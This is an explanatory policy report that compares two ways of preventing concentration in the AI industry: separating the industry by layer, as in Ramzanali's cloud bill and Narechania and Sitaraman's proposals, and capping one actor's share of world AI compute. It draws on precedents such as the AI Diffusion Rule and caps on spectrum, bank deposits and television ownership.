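# Splitting the AI Industry by Layer or Capping Shares of Computing Power: Two Ways to Prevent Concentration

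## What are vertical separation and compute-share caps, and what harm are they meant to prevent?

Vertical separation and compute-share caps are two kinds of rules meant to prevent a few actors from controlling advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Vertical separation bars a company in one layer of the AI industry, such as cloud computing, from owning or controlling a business in another, such as building AI models. A compute-share cap limits the percentage of the world's AI computing power that any one actor may own or use. Lawyers who study monopoly have argued for separation in some detail, drawing on public utility law. The cap is a less developed idea, with similar proposals in competition policy, AI safety and arms control.

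### The AI stack and its computing power

People in the industry call its layers the "AI stack". *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, a policy brief by the legal scholars Sitaraman and Narechania, counts four. The bottom layer is hardware, the chips that do the calculating, most of which Nvidia designs. The second is cloud computing, in which companies such as Microsoft fill data centres with chips and rent out the capacity. The third is models, which are trained systems such as OpenAI's GPT-4. The companies that build the most capable general models are called frontier developers. The top layer is applications, the products people use, of which OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best known. In the brief's example, a person who types a question into ChatGPT uses an application that calls GPT-4, which runs in Microsoft's data centres on Nvidia chips. Some companies work in several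 layers. Google designs AI chips, rents out cloud capacity, trains the Gemini models and puts them into its search engine.

"Compute" is the processing power used to develop and run AI systems. It is counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single calculations such as a multiplication. The size of a training run is given in FLOP, and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second. Because chips vary, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same processing power. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, gives the H100's rated speed as 1,979 trillion operations per second with 8-bit numbers. Google's TPUv7 chip is about 2.3 times as fast, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts a million of them as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that, on this measure, the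 five largest hyperscalers, the companies with the biggest data-centre fleets (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle), held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

Suppose a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP on 10,000 H100s. Training mostly uses more precise 16-bit numbers, which roughly halve the chip's top speed, and no training run keeps its chips at top speed throughout. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that training large models on a close relative of the H100 achieves roughly 15 to 35 per cent of the peak. At 25 per cent, the run takes about 47 days.

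Building a model in this way uses training compute. Developers also need experiment compute, for the research trials that help them decide what to train, and inference compute, for running finished models to answer users. Training takes a fairly small share of the total. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that the final training runs of its released models took 9.6 per cent of it. At two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, the figures were 22.6 and 12.3 per cent. These are shares of spending. Experiments leave chips idle more often, so training's share of the actual operations is probably somewhat higher. The figures also exclude inference. In 2025 OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between inference and research and development, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). If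 the 2024 proportion still held, the final runs behind OpenAI's released models took roughly a twentieth of all the compute it used that year.

Regulators are drawn to compute because they can find it and count it. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, contrast it with the other technical ingredients of AI, data and algorithms, which anyone can copy once they leak. Chips are physical objects kept in large buildings that use a lot of electricity. Their owners can stop other people from using them, and only a handful of companies can make the advanced ones. Sastry and colleagues also warn that compute alone does not determine what an AI system can do, and that badly designed controls could themselves centralise power.

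### The two rules

Vertical separation is a type of structural separation, the legal term for rules that "limit the lines of business in which a firm can engage", in a definition that Sitaraman and Narechania quote. In the AI stack, such a rule would bar a company from operating on both sides of a line between two layers. Sitaraman and Narechania single out the line between the cloud and everything above it. A company that rents out data centres could then not also sell models or applications, so it would have no model of its own to favour over its customers' models. A milder rule would let the company keep both businesses but require it to treat its own models and its customers' models alike. Sitaraman and Narechania see a large practical advantage in separation, because a regulator only has to check whether the company is in the forbidden business, whereas enforcing equal treatment requires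 ongoing monitoring of its behaviour.

A compute-share cap lets a company work in every layer but limits its share of all AI compute to a set percentage, say 20 per cent. The same limit applies to every actor. The rule's drafters have to decide whether the percentage refers to ownership or use. An actor's ownership share is the part of the world's AI compute that it owns, and its use share is the part it runs its work on, including chips it rents. The two shares differ widely for many companies.

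The published proposals nearest to such a cap differ in form and purpose. *LLM Harms* (2025), a survey of the literature, reports in a single sentence that antitrust scholars have argued for "compute quotas" modelled on spectrum caps, which telecoms regulators use to limit how much of the radio spectrum one operator may hold. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) considers caps on the total operations one actor may use in a period and on the combined speed of the AI chips at its disposal. Both caps are absolute amounts rather than shares, and they are meant to delay dangerous AI systems, which would be a reason to cap everybody even if all developers were the same size. Aarne and Petrie's *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) has a purpose closer to preventing concentration. It studies chips with an extra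 processor that can make verifiable claims about what the chip has done and will do. Among the uses it discusses are "balance of power guarantees", which are limits on total data-centre compute that would stop one state from getting too far ahead of the others.

A compute-share cap also differs from a fixed compute threshold, which is a limit or legal trigger set at an absolute amount of computation, such as 10^25 FLOP. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a regime with such a threshold, in which governments would prohibit all training runs above a set size and gather all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres. A threshold applies to any developer's training run of the given size and stays the same until someone changes it, whereas a company's share also depends on how much compute everyone else has. If a company doubles its compute in a year when the world's total triples,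 its share falls by a third, even though it may have crossed a fixed threshold.

### Market power and a decisive capability lead

Market power is the ability to charge high prices or shut out rivals because customers have nowhere else to go. Most of the abuses that Sitaraman and Narechania list are uses of market power. A cloud company might offer better terms to a developer in which it holds a stake, as Microsoft could do with OpenAI. It might make leaving expensive by charging customers to move their data out. It might copy a customer's product and sell its own version, which several firms have accused Amazon's cloud business of doing. Sitaraman and Narechania also worry about the military's dependence on a few suppliers and the political influence of a few rich companies. But separation works through the market, by removing a company's reason and opportunity to favour its own subsidiary.

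A decisive capability lead is an AI advantage so large that rivals, courts or governments could no longer check the company or state that holds it. The older term "decisive strategic advantage" describes a stronger position. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, which refers readers to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), defines it as superiority sufficient for complete world domination. The holder of a decisive capability lead need not rule anybody, so long as nobody can make it stop. Stead and Hobbs's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* describes much the same danger as an order that "cannot be meaningfully contested or reversed". It names several ways an actor could gain the necessary advantage. The advantage could build up slowly as a lead reinforces itself, open suddenly if AI systems begin to improve AI systems, or pass to somebody who hacks or seizes the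 systems of others.

In *Extreme power concentration*, written for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes how concentration could happen suddenly. One developer automates AI research before the others do. Its systems design better systems, which do the next round of research faster, and its lead grows. Competitors start the same process some months later, but they may never catch up if the initial gap was wide enough or the first burst of progress large enough. Hadshar also gives reasons to doubt this story. The burst might fizzle out and let competitors catch up, or progress might come to depend less on expensive training, so that more companies could reach the frontier. The main question is whether a lead reinforces itself or only brings the temporary gains of moving first, and RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) builds its framework on that distinction.

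An ordinary commercial version of the loop already exists, and it connects the two harms. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes how access to compute makes better models possible, better models attract customers and developers, and their money pays for the next round of data centres. Market power in one layer can therefore help finance a lead in another.

Still, an actor can have either one without the other. Nvidia's chips made up 83 per cent of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, according to Stead and Hobbs. That gives Nvidia a great deal of market power, but its customers make the most advanced models. In the opposite case, a developer might face stiff competition, sell its public models cheaply, and keep a far better one for its own research. A competition authority that watched prices and contracts would find nothing wrong.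 Hadshar notes that companies already use some models without releasing them.

The remedies for market power and for a decisive capability lead also differ. Sitaraman and Narechania want rules in advance because antitrust cases take years and deal with one abuse at a time, as their longer article, *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, explains. A late judgment against market power is worse than an early rule but still useful, since a court can fine a company or break it up. It would be no use against a decisive capability lead, because the holder is by definition beyond the court's reach. The argument for acting early is therefore even stronger for a capability lead, but that doesn't mean separation is the right rule. Separation took shape as a remedy for market power, and the article's stated subject is market concentration and its harms. Whether separation would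 also stop one actor from pulling decisively ahead is a different question, and the more pressing one if such a lead is possible at all.

### An invented example

A made-up industry helps distinguish owning compute from using it. Suppose the world has 100 units of AI compute, so each unit is one per cent of the total. Firm A is a large technology company with its own AI lab and a cloud business. Firm B only rents out data centres. Lab C and Lab D are frontier developers, and "everyone else" covers all other companies, universities and governments.

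| Actor | Owns | Rents out | Rents from others | Uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 25 | 15 (8 to Lab C, 7 to everyone else) | 0 | 10, in its own AI lab |
| Firm B | 30 | 30 (12 to Lab C, 18 to everyone else) | 0 | 0 |
| Lab C | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Lab D | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Everyone else | 40 | 0 | 25 | 65 |
| Total | 100 | 45 | 45 | 100 |

Most of these firms have rough real-world counterparts. Firm A resembles Google, which divides its compute among its lab, its other products and its cloud customers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Lab C stands for OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all the compute they use. Lab D is like xAI before SpaceX bought it, when it was the only major stand-alone developer that owned most of its compute. Firm B is the least realistic.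 Oracle also uses its AI chips mainly to serve cloud customers, but Google is the largest owner, so no company without a frontier lab comes near 30 per cent.

Firm B is the largest single owner in the table and develops no AI. Lab C uses the most compute of any frontier developer, twice as much as Firm A's lab, but owns none of it. A register of chip owners would therefore list B first and omit C. C depends entirely on rental contracts with two firms, one of which, Firm A, is also its competitor. C's 20 per cent share would be higher if the total included only the compute that frontier developers use.

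The remaining questions about the rules are which would do more to keep any one actor from gaining a decisive capability lead, and which limits something that a regulator could measure and police even when an actor has every reason to hide it.

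## How would a law splitting the AI stack by layer work?

A law that splits the AI industry by layer has to specify where each layer ends, which layers one company may not own together, how large a stake counts as ownership, when companies must sell, and what keeps them from buying back in. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman) deals mainly with the choice of layers and leaves open whether Congress, regulators or courts should impose the rule. *How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali, 2025), a plan from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university research group, gives the fullest answer to the other questions and includes the text of a bill for the US Congress.

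### Choosing the layers

The cloud is hard to define because cloud companies sell hundreds of products. Engineers usually sort these into three types. Infrastructure as a service is the rental of bare computing capacity and storage. Platform as a service adds tools with which customers build and run their own programs. Software as a service is a finished program that people use over the internet, such as web-based email. Ramzanali would group infrastructure and platforms together, because he doesn't think a law could separate them today. AI models, AI applications and software as a service would form a second group, and no company could own businesses in both.

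Narechania and Sitaraman draw almost the same line. They want computing capacity to become a commodity like electricity, which suppliers sell regardless of what the customer does with it. They also expect cloud companies to improve their services more once they can no longer profit from owning the products built on them.

*Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market*, by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, lists possible bans. One would keep cloud companies out of the market for foundation models, the large general models on which other products run. Others would make Big Tech companies divest their cloud businesses, keep model companies out of other AI markets, or stop chip designers from investing in AI developers. Another would bar Big Tech companies from owning energy companies and data centres. The list lacks the definitions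 and thresholds a law would need.

Ramzanali lists the AI chips that Amazon, Microsoft and Google design among the industry's conflicts of interest, but his bill would let cloud companies keep designing them. Of the three proposals, only AI Now's would separate chip designers from other companies, and it would restrict them only as investors.

Ramzanali's ban covers any line of business that makes an AI model available to customers, which, read literally, includes models built by someone else. Amazon's cloud business has a service called Bedrock that offers customers models from Anthropic and others. A stand-alone Amazon cloud company might have to close Bedrock, even though a service offering many developers' models seems close to the neutral platform that the proponents want.

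The bill also exempts private clouds, meaning data centres that a company uses only for its own work. Ramzanali accepts that this leaves some vertical integration in place, such as Meta's data centres, but he prefers a rule that regulators can administer, since companies of all sizes run their own computers. However, the bill sets no minimum size for a cloud provider, so an AI developer that rented out spare chips would lose the exemption and have to give up either the rental business or its models. It would therefore have a good reason to leave the chips idle or use them itself.

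### Deciding who counts as an owner

Under Ramzanali's bill, one company controls another if it holds at least 25 per cent of the other's stock, or has a right to at least 25 per cent of its profits, or of its assets if it dissolves. The power to name a quarter of the directors counts too. The bill also applies a broader test, which the US government already uses when it reviews foreign takeovers, under which contracts or special shares can amount to control if they let the holder decide important matters.

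The bill goes further and forbids a "beneficial interest", which Ramzanali defines as access to another company's competitively sensitive information or the ability to affect its strategic decisions. This clause has no percentage threshold and would catch minority stakes, but it is also the vaguest. A cloud company that hosts an AI developer learns how much compute the developer orders and when, which is competitively sensitive information. Under a literal reading, supplying the developer could therefore count as having an interest in it, and the law would forbid the ordinary cloud business it is meant to protect. A court would probably avoid that reading, but the drafters could remove the doubt by adding a sentence.

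### Selling, and staying out

Companies would have 12 months from the bill's enactment to separate. Within the first six months, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US government's standards agency, would publish a list of common infrastructure and platform products to help companies determine where to split. The 12-month deadline would hold even if the list came late.

Ramzanali describes a divestment in which the parent sells shares in its cloud business, so Amazon, for example, would sell Amazon Web Services. Another common method is a spin-off, in which the parent's shareholders receive shares in the new company, so the two companies start with the same owners. This hardly matters for most shareholders, but Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold about half the votes in Google's parent, Alphabet, and could choose the boards of both halves. The bill seems designed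 to address this, because it treats anyone who controls a cloud provider as a cloud provider too. Page and Brin would probably have to give up their votes in one of the companies. The bill also bars the cloud company's officers, directors, employees and contractors from working for the other company at the same time, to stop information passing between them.

Because the ban is permanent, a cloud company that bought a model developer ten years later would break the law in the same way as one that never sold. The Federal Trade Commission, the Justice Department or a state attorney general could sue it, and an injured competitor could sue for three times its losses. Slower re-entry, such as a platform adding one AI feature after another, would be harder to catch. The bill also lets a cloud company develop AI models of any size to improve its own operations, provided it doesn't offer them to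 customers. A cloud company could therefore train a very advanced model and use it privately without breaking the rule.

### Equal treatment

A cloud company that has been separated from its subsidiary can still favour some customers or overcharge all of them. Narechania and Sitaraman therefore want non-discrimination duties at several layers as well as separation. Chip designers and manufacturers would have to serve customers equally while chips are scarce. Cloud providers would have to accept all customers at published, uniform prices. Sellers of access to data and to foundation models could face similar duties, and regulators might in some cases set prices directly.

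Ramzanali proposes detailed duties, but only for cloud providers. A provider could not discriminate among similar customers in access, price or quality, or give its affiliates priority when chips are scarce. It could not use customers' private data to plan competing products, or charge them for moving their data out. The bill would also forbid volume discounts and free credits, two of the main ways cloud companies attract start-ups. AI Now suggests rules against self-preferencing and discrimination by the largest cloud companies, without going into detail.

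### Google, Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX in late 2026

Different parts of the law would affect different companies. The table applies Ramzanali's 25 per cent stock test to the main links between computing power and models.

| Link | Stake in late 2026 | Does it reach 25 per cent? |
|---|---|---|
| Google and its Gemini models | Full ownership | Yes |
| SpaceX and xAI | Full ownership | Yes, but the ban applies only if SpaceX rents out computing capacity |
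| Microsoft and OpenAI | About 24 per cent | No |
| Amazon and Anthropic | 14.7 per cent | No |
| Google and Anthropic | 13.7 per cent | No |

Google is the clearest example. The bill would separate Google Cloud from Gemini, from the search engine and other products that use Gemini, and from Workspace, Google's office software, whose subscriptions Google currently counts as cloud revenue. Google's chip designers could stay with the cloud business. But the private-cloud exemption would also let Google keep the data centres that serve its own models and sell only those it rents out. In the invented industry from the previous section, Firm A would sell the business that rents out 15 units and keep the 10 units its lab uses. Lab C would no longer rent from a competitor, but nobody's use of compute would change.

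Microsoft would have to split regardless of what it did about OpenAI, because it owns both the Azure cloud and Microsoft 365, its office software. It has recently been moving toward combining the two. According to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026), Microsoft now reports Azure and the business part of Microsoft 365 in a single segment, which had sales of $76.8 billion in the quarter to September.

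Microsoft's stake in OpenAI shows how a small change in ownership can affect whether one company counts as controlling another. Microsoft held about 27 per cent after OpenAI restructured in October 2025, 25 per cent in June 2026 and 24 per cent in September. On the stock test, it probably controlled OpenAI in June but no longer did by September, although the two companies' dealings continued much as before. OpenAI also reportedly pays Microsoft 20 per cent of its revenue, up to a total cap, under a deal that runs to 2030, though neither company has confirmed the percentage. A fifth of revenue is worth more than a quarter of profits for any company with a profit margin below 80 per cent. The bill counts rights to profits but doesn't mention revenue, so a lawyer could argue either way about whether the revenue share counts.

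Most of the money that passes between Microsoft and OpenAI seems to be payment for computing. Microsoft took in $10 billion from OpenAI in the September quarter. International Business Times' *Microsoft Shares Slide 3%* cites a report that OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year in the autumn. If Microsoft's share of that revenue is 20 per cent, it came to roughly $2.5 billion for the quarter, and OpenAI paid most of the other $7.5 billion as an ordinary cloud customer. Only the equal-treatment duties in a separation law would affect OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft for computing.

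Amazon and Google, Anthropic's largest outside investors, hold a class of stock that carries no votes, while the founders' company holds a projected 50.1 per cent of the voting power, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). The stakes in the table come from Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*, which cites a filing made just before Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. Amazon would own 23.8 per cent if it converted all its loan notes into shares, which is still below the 25 per cent line. The two companies' stakes pass that line only when added together, and the bill counts each holder separately.

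Amazon and Google rent chips to Anthropic, resell its models and sell AI of their own (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*). Whether they would have to sell their Anthropic shares depends on the vague clause about beneficial interest and on who holds the shares after a break-up. Without its cloud business, Amazon would no longer be a cloud provider and could keep its shares. AI Now's ban on investment by chip designers would also affect Nvidia and AMD, which are among seven technology companies that together bought $26 billion of Anthropic shares alongside the public offering (Asianet Newsable, *Anthropic IPO*).

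SpaceX owns both xAI, which develops the Grok models, and the data centres that train them. In this respect it is as vertically integrated as Google, but Ramzanali's bill would not apply to it as long as it rented no computing capacity to others.

### Three earlier separations

Ramzanali cites many American precedents. The oldest that resembles his rule is the commodities clause of the Hepburn Act of 1906, which forbade railroads to carry most goods in which they had an interest. It was aimed mainly at coal, because railroads in Pennsylvania owned mines and could favour them over independent mines that needed the same trains. In 1909 the Supreme Court decided that a railroad did not have an interest in a company's coal merely because it owned shares in the company, so railroads could comply by putting their mines into companies whose stock they held. Later judgments narrowed this loophole,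 but the Court did not rule against the Reading railroad's control of its coal company until 1920. Congress dropped the clause in 1995. Amazon's non-voting shares in Anthropic raise much the same question about whether owning shares counts as having an interest, and a new law would do better to answer it in the text than to leave it to the courts.

The Banking Act of 1933, usually called Glass-Steagall, separated ordinary banking from the business of issuing and trading securities. Like Ramzanali's bill, it gave companies a year to comply. J.P. Morgan chose to remain a bank, and some of its partners left to found Morgan Stanley. The separation held for decades, then weakened as the Federal Reserve loosened the limit on banks' affiliates. The law barred banks from having affiliates "engaged principally" in securities, but from 1987 the Federal Reserve allowed affiliates that earned up to 5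 per cent of their revenue from the forbidden business. It raised the limit to 10 per cent and then, in 1996, to 25 per cent. In 1998 Citicorp merged with Travelers, an insurance group that owned a large securities firm, and a year later Congress repealed the ban on such affiliations.

AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system, split in 1984 to settle an antitrust case that the government had brought ten years earlier. It gave up its local telephone companies and kept long-distance calls and equipment manufacturing. The settlement barred the local companies, which every long-distance carrier needed to reach its customers, from offering long-distance service across regions. The breakup is probably the best evidence that separation can work. AT&T's share of long-distance revenue fell from about 90 per cent to around half by the mid-1990s, as rivals such as MCI and Sprint gained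 equal access to local lines. But in 1996 Congress replaced the ban with conditions under which the local companies could enter the long-distance market. One of them, SBC, bought AT&T in 2005 and took its name.

### The economic objections

The most concrete objection is that a separation law would reduce funding for start-ups. Castro makes this case against a different measure in *How DOJ's Proposal to Break Up Google Would Hurt U.S. Competitiveness*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank. In the antitrust case over Google's search engine, the Justice Department had asked the court to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies, a demand it dropped in March 2025. Castro's reasoning also applies to a separation law. He notes that Google put $2 billion into Anthropic in 2023 and $2.7 billion into Character.AI in 2024, and that both companies remained free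 to use other clouds. A ban on such investments would remove an important source of funding for young companies with very high costs. It would also keep a large company from buying a small one and offering its product to millions of people at once.

Proponents answer that the funding comes with conditions. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes deals in which cloud companies trade discounted compute for equity or technology licences. A start-up that would rather stay independent may have to accept such a deal to compete with rivals that already get cheaper compute this way. CSET argues that Microsoft probably could not have obtained such good terms from OpenAI without its cloud service, Azure.

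Anthropic's share sale suggests that the leading developers no longer depend on cloud companies for capital. At $78 a share, the top of the range it first advertised, its 801 million new shares would raise about $62 billion from the public, more than twice what the seven technology companies paid. But that is little help to a company at the stage Anthropic had reached in 2023. Ramzanali's bill would be particularly hard on such companies because it would ban the investments and also the free credits and volume discounts that make early experiments affordable. A version that allowed credits but required a provider to offer them to all start-ups on the same terms would answer much of this objection.

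Separation may also raise costs. CSET argues for splitting off the cloud because Google, Microsoft and Amazon get compute at marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more unit, while other developers pay a premium. Economists would also see getting compute at marginal cost as an efficiency. A separated lab that had to rent would pay the premium too, and might pass it on to customers. Proponents reply that the premium is high because three companies dominate the cloud, and that equal terms would let more developers compete.

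Ramzanali adds that shareholders might gain from a break-up, because a stand-alone cloud could win customers who now hesitate to buy from a competitor. He relies on the opinions of investors and former executives, and shareholders could benefit without anyone else benefiting. None of these works measures how much of the integrated companies' advantage comes from real savings and how much from market power, which is the main thing one would want to know before ordering a break-up.

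CCIA's *Intense Competition Across the AI Stack* (2025), from a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, argues that integrated companies compete hard with one another. Microsoft put an AI assistant into its office software, and Google soon did the same in Gmail and Docs. The cloud companies' own chips are among Nvidia's most serious competitors. CCIA also counts at least 94 companies that have developed more than 250 foundation models since 2018, over half of them under open licences, and warns that a blanket ban on vertical integration could halt this progress. Few of those 94 companies compete at the frontier, so the count is weak evidence of competition there. Narechania and Sitaraman point out that an open model still needs somebody's cloud to run on. They expect separation to help innovation, as they believe it did when regulators separated the companies that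 carried internet traffic from those that built services on it.

CCIA has a good point about chips, but it counts more against AI Now's wider options than against Ramzanali's bill, which would leave chip design with the cloud. CCIA's argument is stronger for models. Google's lab is one of the few that can challenge OpenAI and Anthropic without raising outside money, because it belongs to Google. If the lab had to rent all its compute after a break-up, one of the strongest competitors at the frontier might become weaker. If it kept its own data centres under the private-cloud exemption, competition would suffer much less, but the lab would keep most of the advantage that the break-up was supposed to remove.

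## How would a cap on one actor's share of compute work?

A compute-share cap would directly limit how much compute one actor could own, whereas under a separation law Google could double the data centres it was allowed to keep. To write a cap, legislators would have to decide whose chips to add together, which chips to count, what percentage to allow, and what happens to a company that exceeds it.

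Nobody seems to have published a proposal that settles these points for one company's share of the world's AI compute. The one sentence about compute quotas in *LLM Harms* comes closest. Other writers use similar terms for different measures. *Taking control* (2023), a paper on preventing human extinction from AI, calls for a "global compute cap", meaning a ban on developing any AI system with more than 10^24 FLOP. Connor Leahy, who runs the AI start-up Conjecture, wanted a cap on how much computing power AI companies can use, according to Semafor's *White House could force cloud companies to disclose AI customers*. Sastry and colleagues use "compute caps" to mean physical limits on how many chips an owner can network together.

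*AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes a market in FLOP, similar to the markets in pollution permits. In its mathematical model, companies use fewer FLOP than they would without the scheme, and some might end up better off. The scheme is meant to promote efficiency, and trading could work against a share cap. The market would limit total FLOP but let the richest company buy as many permits as it can afford, unless the law also limits how many one company may hold.

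Precedents for a cap on compute shares come mainly from other industries. Governments have capped shares of radio spectrum, bank deposits and television audiences, and in January 2025 the United States issued an export rule that set percentage limits on AI compute.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

A week before President Biden left office, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls exports, issued the AI Diffusion Rule (*Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, 2025). The rule required a licence to export advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions. Eighteen allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could buy the chips almost freely. China and other countries under a US arms embargo could buy almost none. All other countries, including Poland, Switzerland, India and Saudi Arabia, were in a middle group that could buy limited amounts.

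The percentages applied to companies based in the US or an allied country that wanted to build data centres in the middle group. Such a company could apply to become a "universal validated end user", which spared it from seeking a licence for each shipment. In return, under the regulation reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), it had to keep at least 75 per cent of its AI compute in the US and the allied countries, and no more than 7 per cent in any single country outside them. An American company also had to keep at least half of its compute in the United States. If it had a million H100-equivalents, it could therefore put up to 70,000 of them in Malaysia, and up to 250,000 in all the middle-group countries together.

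The regulation also calculated a company's total by counting every advanced chip that the company, its parents and its subsidiaries owned. It measured the chips in total processing performance, which is roughly a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H100 scores about 15,800. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, the owner of the chips had to apply for the status, even if somebody else owned the building or ran the machines. A separate operator needed its own authorisation. Twice a year the company had to report its chips facility by facility, including those it had lost, damaged or resold. The drafters of a compute-share cap could copy most of these rules.

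They could not copy the limits, because the rule capped the share of its own compute that a company could put in one country, not its share of the world's compute. A company with ten million H100-equivalents could put 700,000 in one middle-group country, ten times as many as the company in the example above. Growth at home increased the allowance abroad, so a company at its 7 per cent limit in Malaysia could add another 7,000 chips there if it installed 93,000 somewhere else. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the real example of the software and cloud company Oracle, whose planned $6.5 billion of spending in Malaysia would probably have taken it over 7 per cent. CSIS notes that Oracle could in theory have fixed this by expanding quickly in allied countries. Under a rule against concentration, that expansion would instead bring a company closer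 to its limit.

The limits were not very demanding for the industry as a whole. According to data from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, cited by CSIS, more than half of AI data-centre capacity was in the United States, and more than three quarters was in the US and the allied countries combined. But the limits would have hurt companies like Oracle that had planned differently from the rest.

Middle-group buyers without validated status shared a national allocation of 790 million units of total processing performance for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Once that was used up, the Bureau would refuse further licences. A government that signed an agreement with Washington on export controls and security could double its allocation. A country's total compute could still exceed its allocation, because some chips didn't count towards it. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips were exempt, according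 to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Chips owned by validated companies didn't count either. Companies from the middle group could apply for a national version of that status and build up to about 320,000 H100-equivalents each by 2027.

One objection to the allocations would also apply to a cap on compute share. *Export Controls on AI Chips* (2025), published by the technology policy think tank ITIF a few days before the rule came out, argues that a seller could hardly know whether its next shipment would take a country over the limit unless a government body added up every company's sales. The Bureau planned to do this itself by totalling the licences it granted and publishing each country's running count. This would have worked for licences, since the Bureau issued all of them. To calculate a company's share of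 the world total, somebody would also have to count the chips that never cross a border and the ones that Chinese companies make for themselves.

The Bureau proposed the rule partly because every export of chips or models raises the risk that somebody steals them or passes them on. Chinese companies had already used foreign subsidiaries to buy chips they could not buy at home. Slowing the spread of large clusters would also give the government time to understand the risks of each generation of models. The Bureau also wanted to protect American leadership, which it thought might require American developers to build large clusters abroad. The White House spoke of "keeping frontier training at home". CSIS reads the rule as an attempt to keep the middle group at least a generation behind the frontier. None of these reasons concerns the concentration of power in one company, and the rule would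 have helped to keep compute concentrated in one country.

The rule never took full effect. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) reports that chip and AI executives objected to it, as did European Union officials. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that it would withdraw the rule and told its staff not to enforce it. The Bureau said the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier. So there is no evidence of how companies would have behaved under the percentage limits.

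The Bureau promised a replacement and issued three guidance documents in the meantime. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) says they cover chips used for training AI models, the diversion of chips to forbidden buyers, and China's own advanced chips. They govern who may use chips and for what purpose, not how many anyone may hold. The Bureau returned to a percentage limit in January 2026, when it began to consider licences for selling China chips at roughly the level of Nvidia's H200. One condition was that a supplier could ship to China at most half as much of a product's computing power as it shipped to customers in the United States. Capacity's *Washington AI Nvidia chip rules could threaten digital sovereignty* describes a later plan to add a layer of federal licensing to AI chip exports, which would give the US government influence over large AI projects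 around the world.

### Caps on spectrum, bank deposits and television

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecoms and broadcasting, adopted its spectrum cap in 1994, as it prepared to auction new frequencies for mobile phones. In any one area, no company could hold more than 45 of the roughly 180 megahertz then available for mobile service, or about a quarter. The FCC counted a stake of 20 per cent or more in another operator as full ownership, and also counted contracts that let one company run another's network. The cap prevented the two established operators in each city from buying up the new frequencies, and new competitors entered.

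The FCC raised the limit to 55 megahertz in 2001 and abolished it at the start of 2003. Since then it has reviewed each deal separately, using a "screen" of about a third of the suitable spectrum in an area. If a company would exceed the screen, the FCC looks more closely but can still approve the deal. In 2019 it approved T-Mobile's purchase of Sprint even though the combined company exceeded the screen in much of the country. Six operators had national networks when the cap ended, and three dominate the market today. The high cost of building networks explains some of this consolidation, but under a fixed cap the merging companies would have had to give up more spectrum.

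Congress capped bank deposits in 1994, when it let banks expand across the country. A bank may not buy a bank in another state if the purchase would leave it with more than 10 per cent of all deposits in insured American institutions. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress extended the cap to savings banks and added a similar limit on the liabilities of large financial companies. But the deposit cap applies only to purchases, so a bank can still grow past it by attracting more customers. JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America have both passed 10 per cent. There is also an exception for failing banks, which allowed JPMorgan to buy First Republic in 2023 when it was already over the limit.

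The limit on television ownership has been less stable. Since 1985 the FCC has limited the share of American households that one owner's stations may reach, whether or not those households watch. The limit started at 25 per cent, and Congress raised it to 35 per cent in 1996. The FCC tried to raise it to 45 per cent in 2003, and Congress set it at 39 per cent the following year. That was just high enough for the owners of CBS and Fox, which had already passed 35 per cent, to keep all their stations.

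A discount for some stations weakened the television limit further. Stations on the higher UHF frequencies originally had poor reception, so the FCC counted only half of the households they reached. Digital broadcasting solved this problem in 2009, but the FCC kept the discount. It abolished the discount in 2016 and restored it a few months later. An owner could therefore reach well over half the country and still count as under the 39 per cent limit. In August 2025 Nexstar, the largest station owner, agreed to buy its competitor Tegna. Together they would reach about 80 per cent of households, so the deal depended on the FCC waiving or raising the limit.

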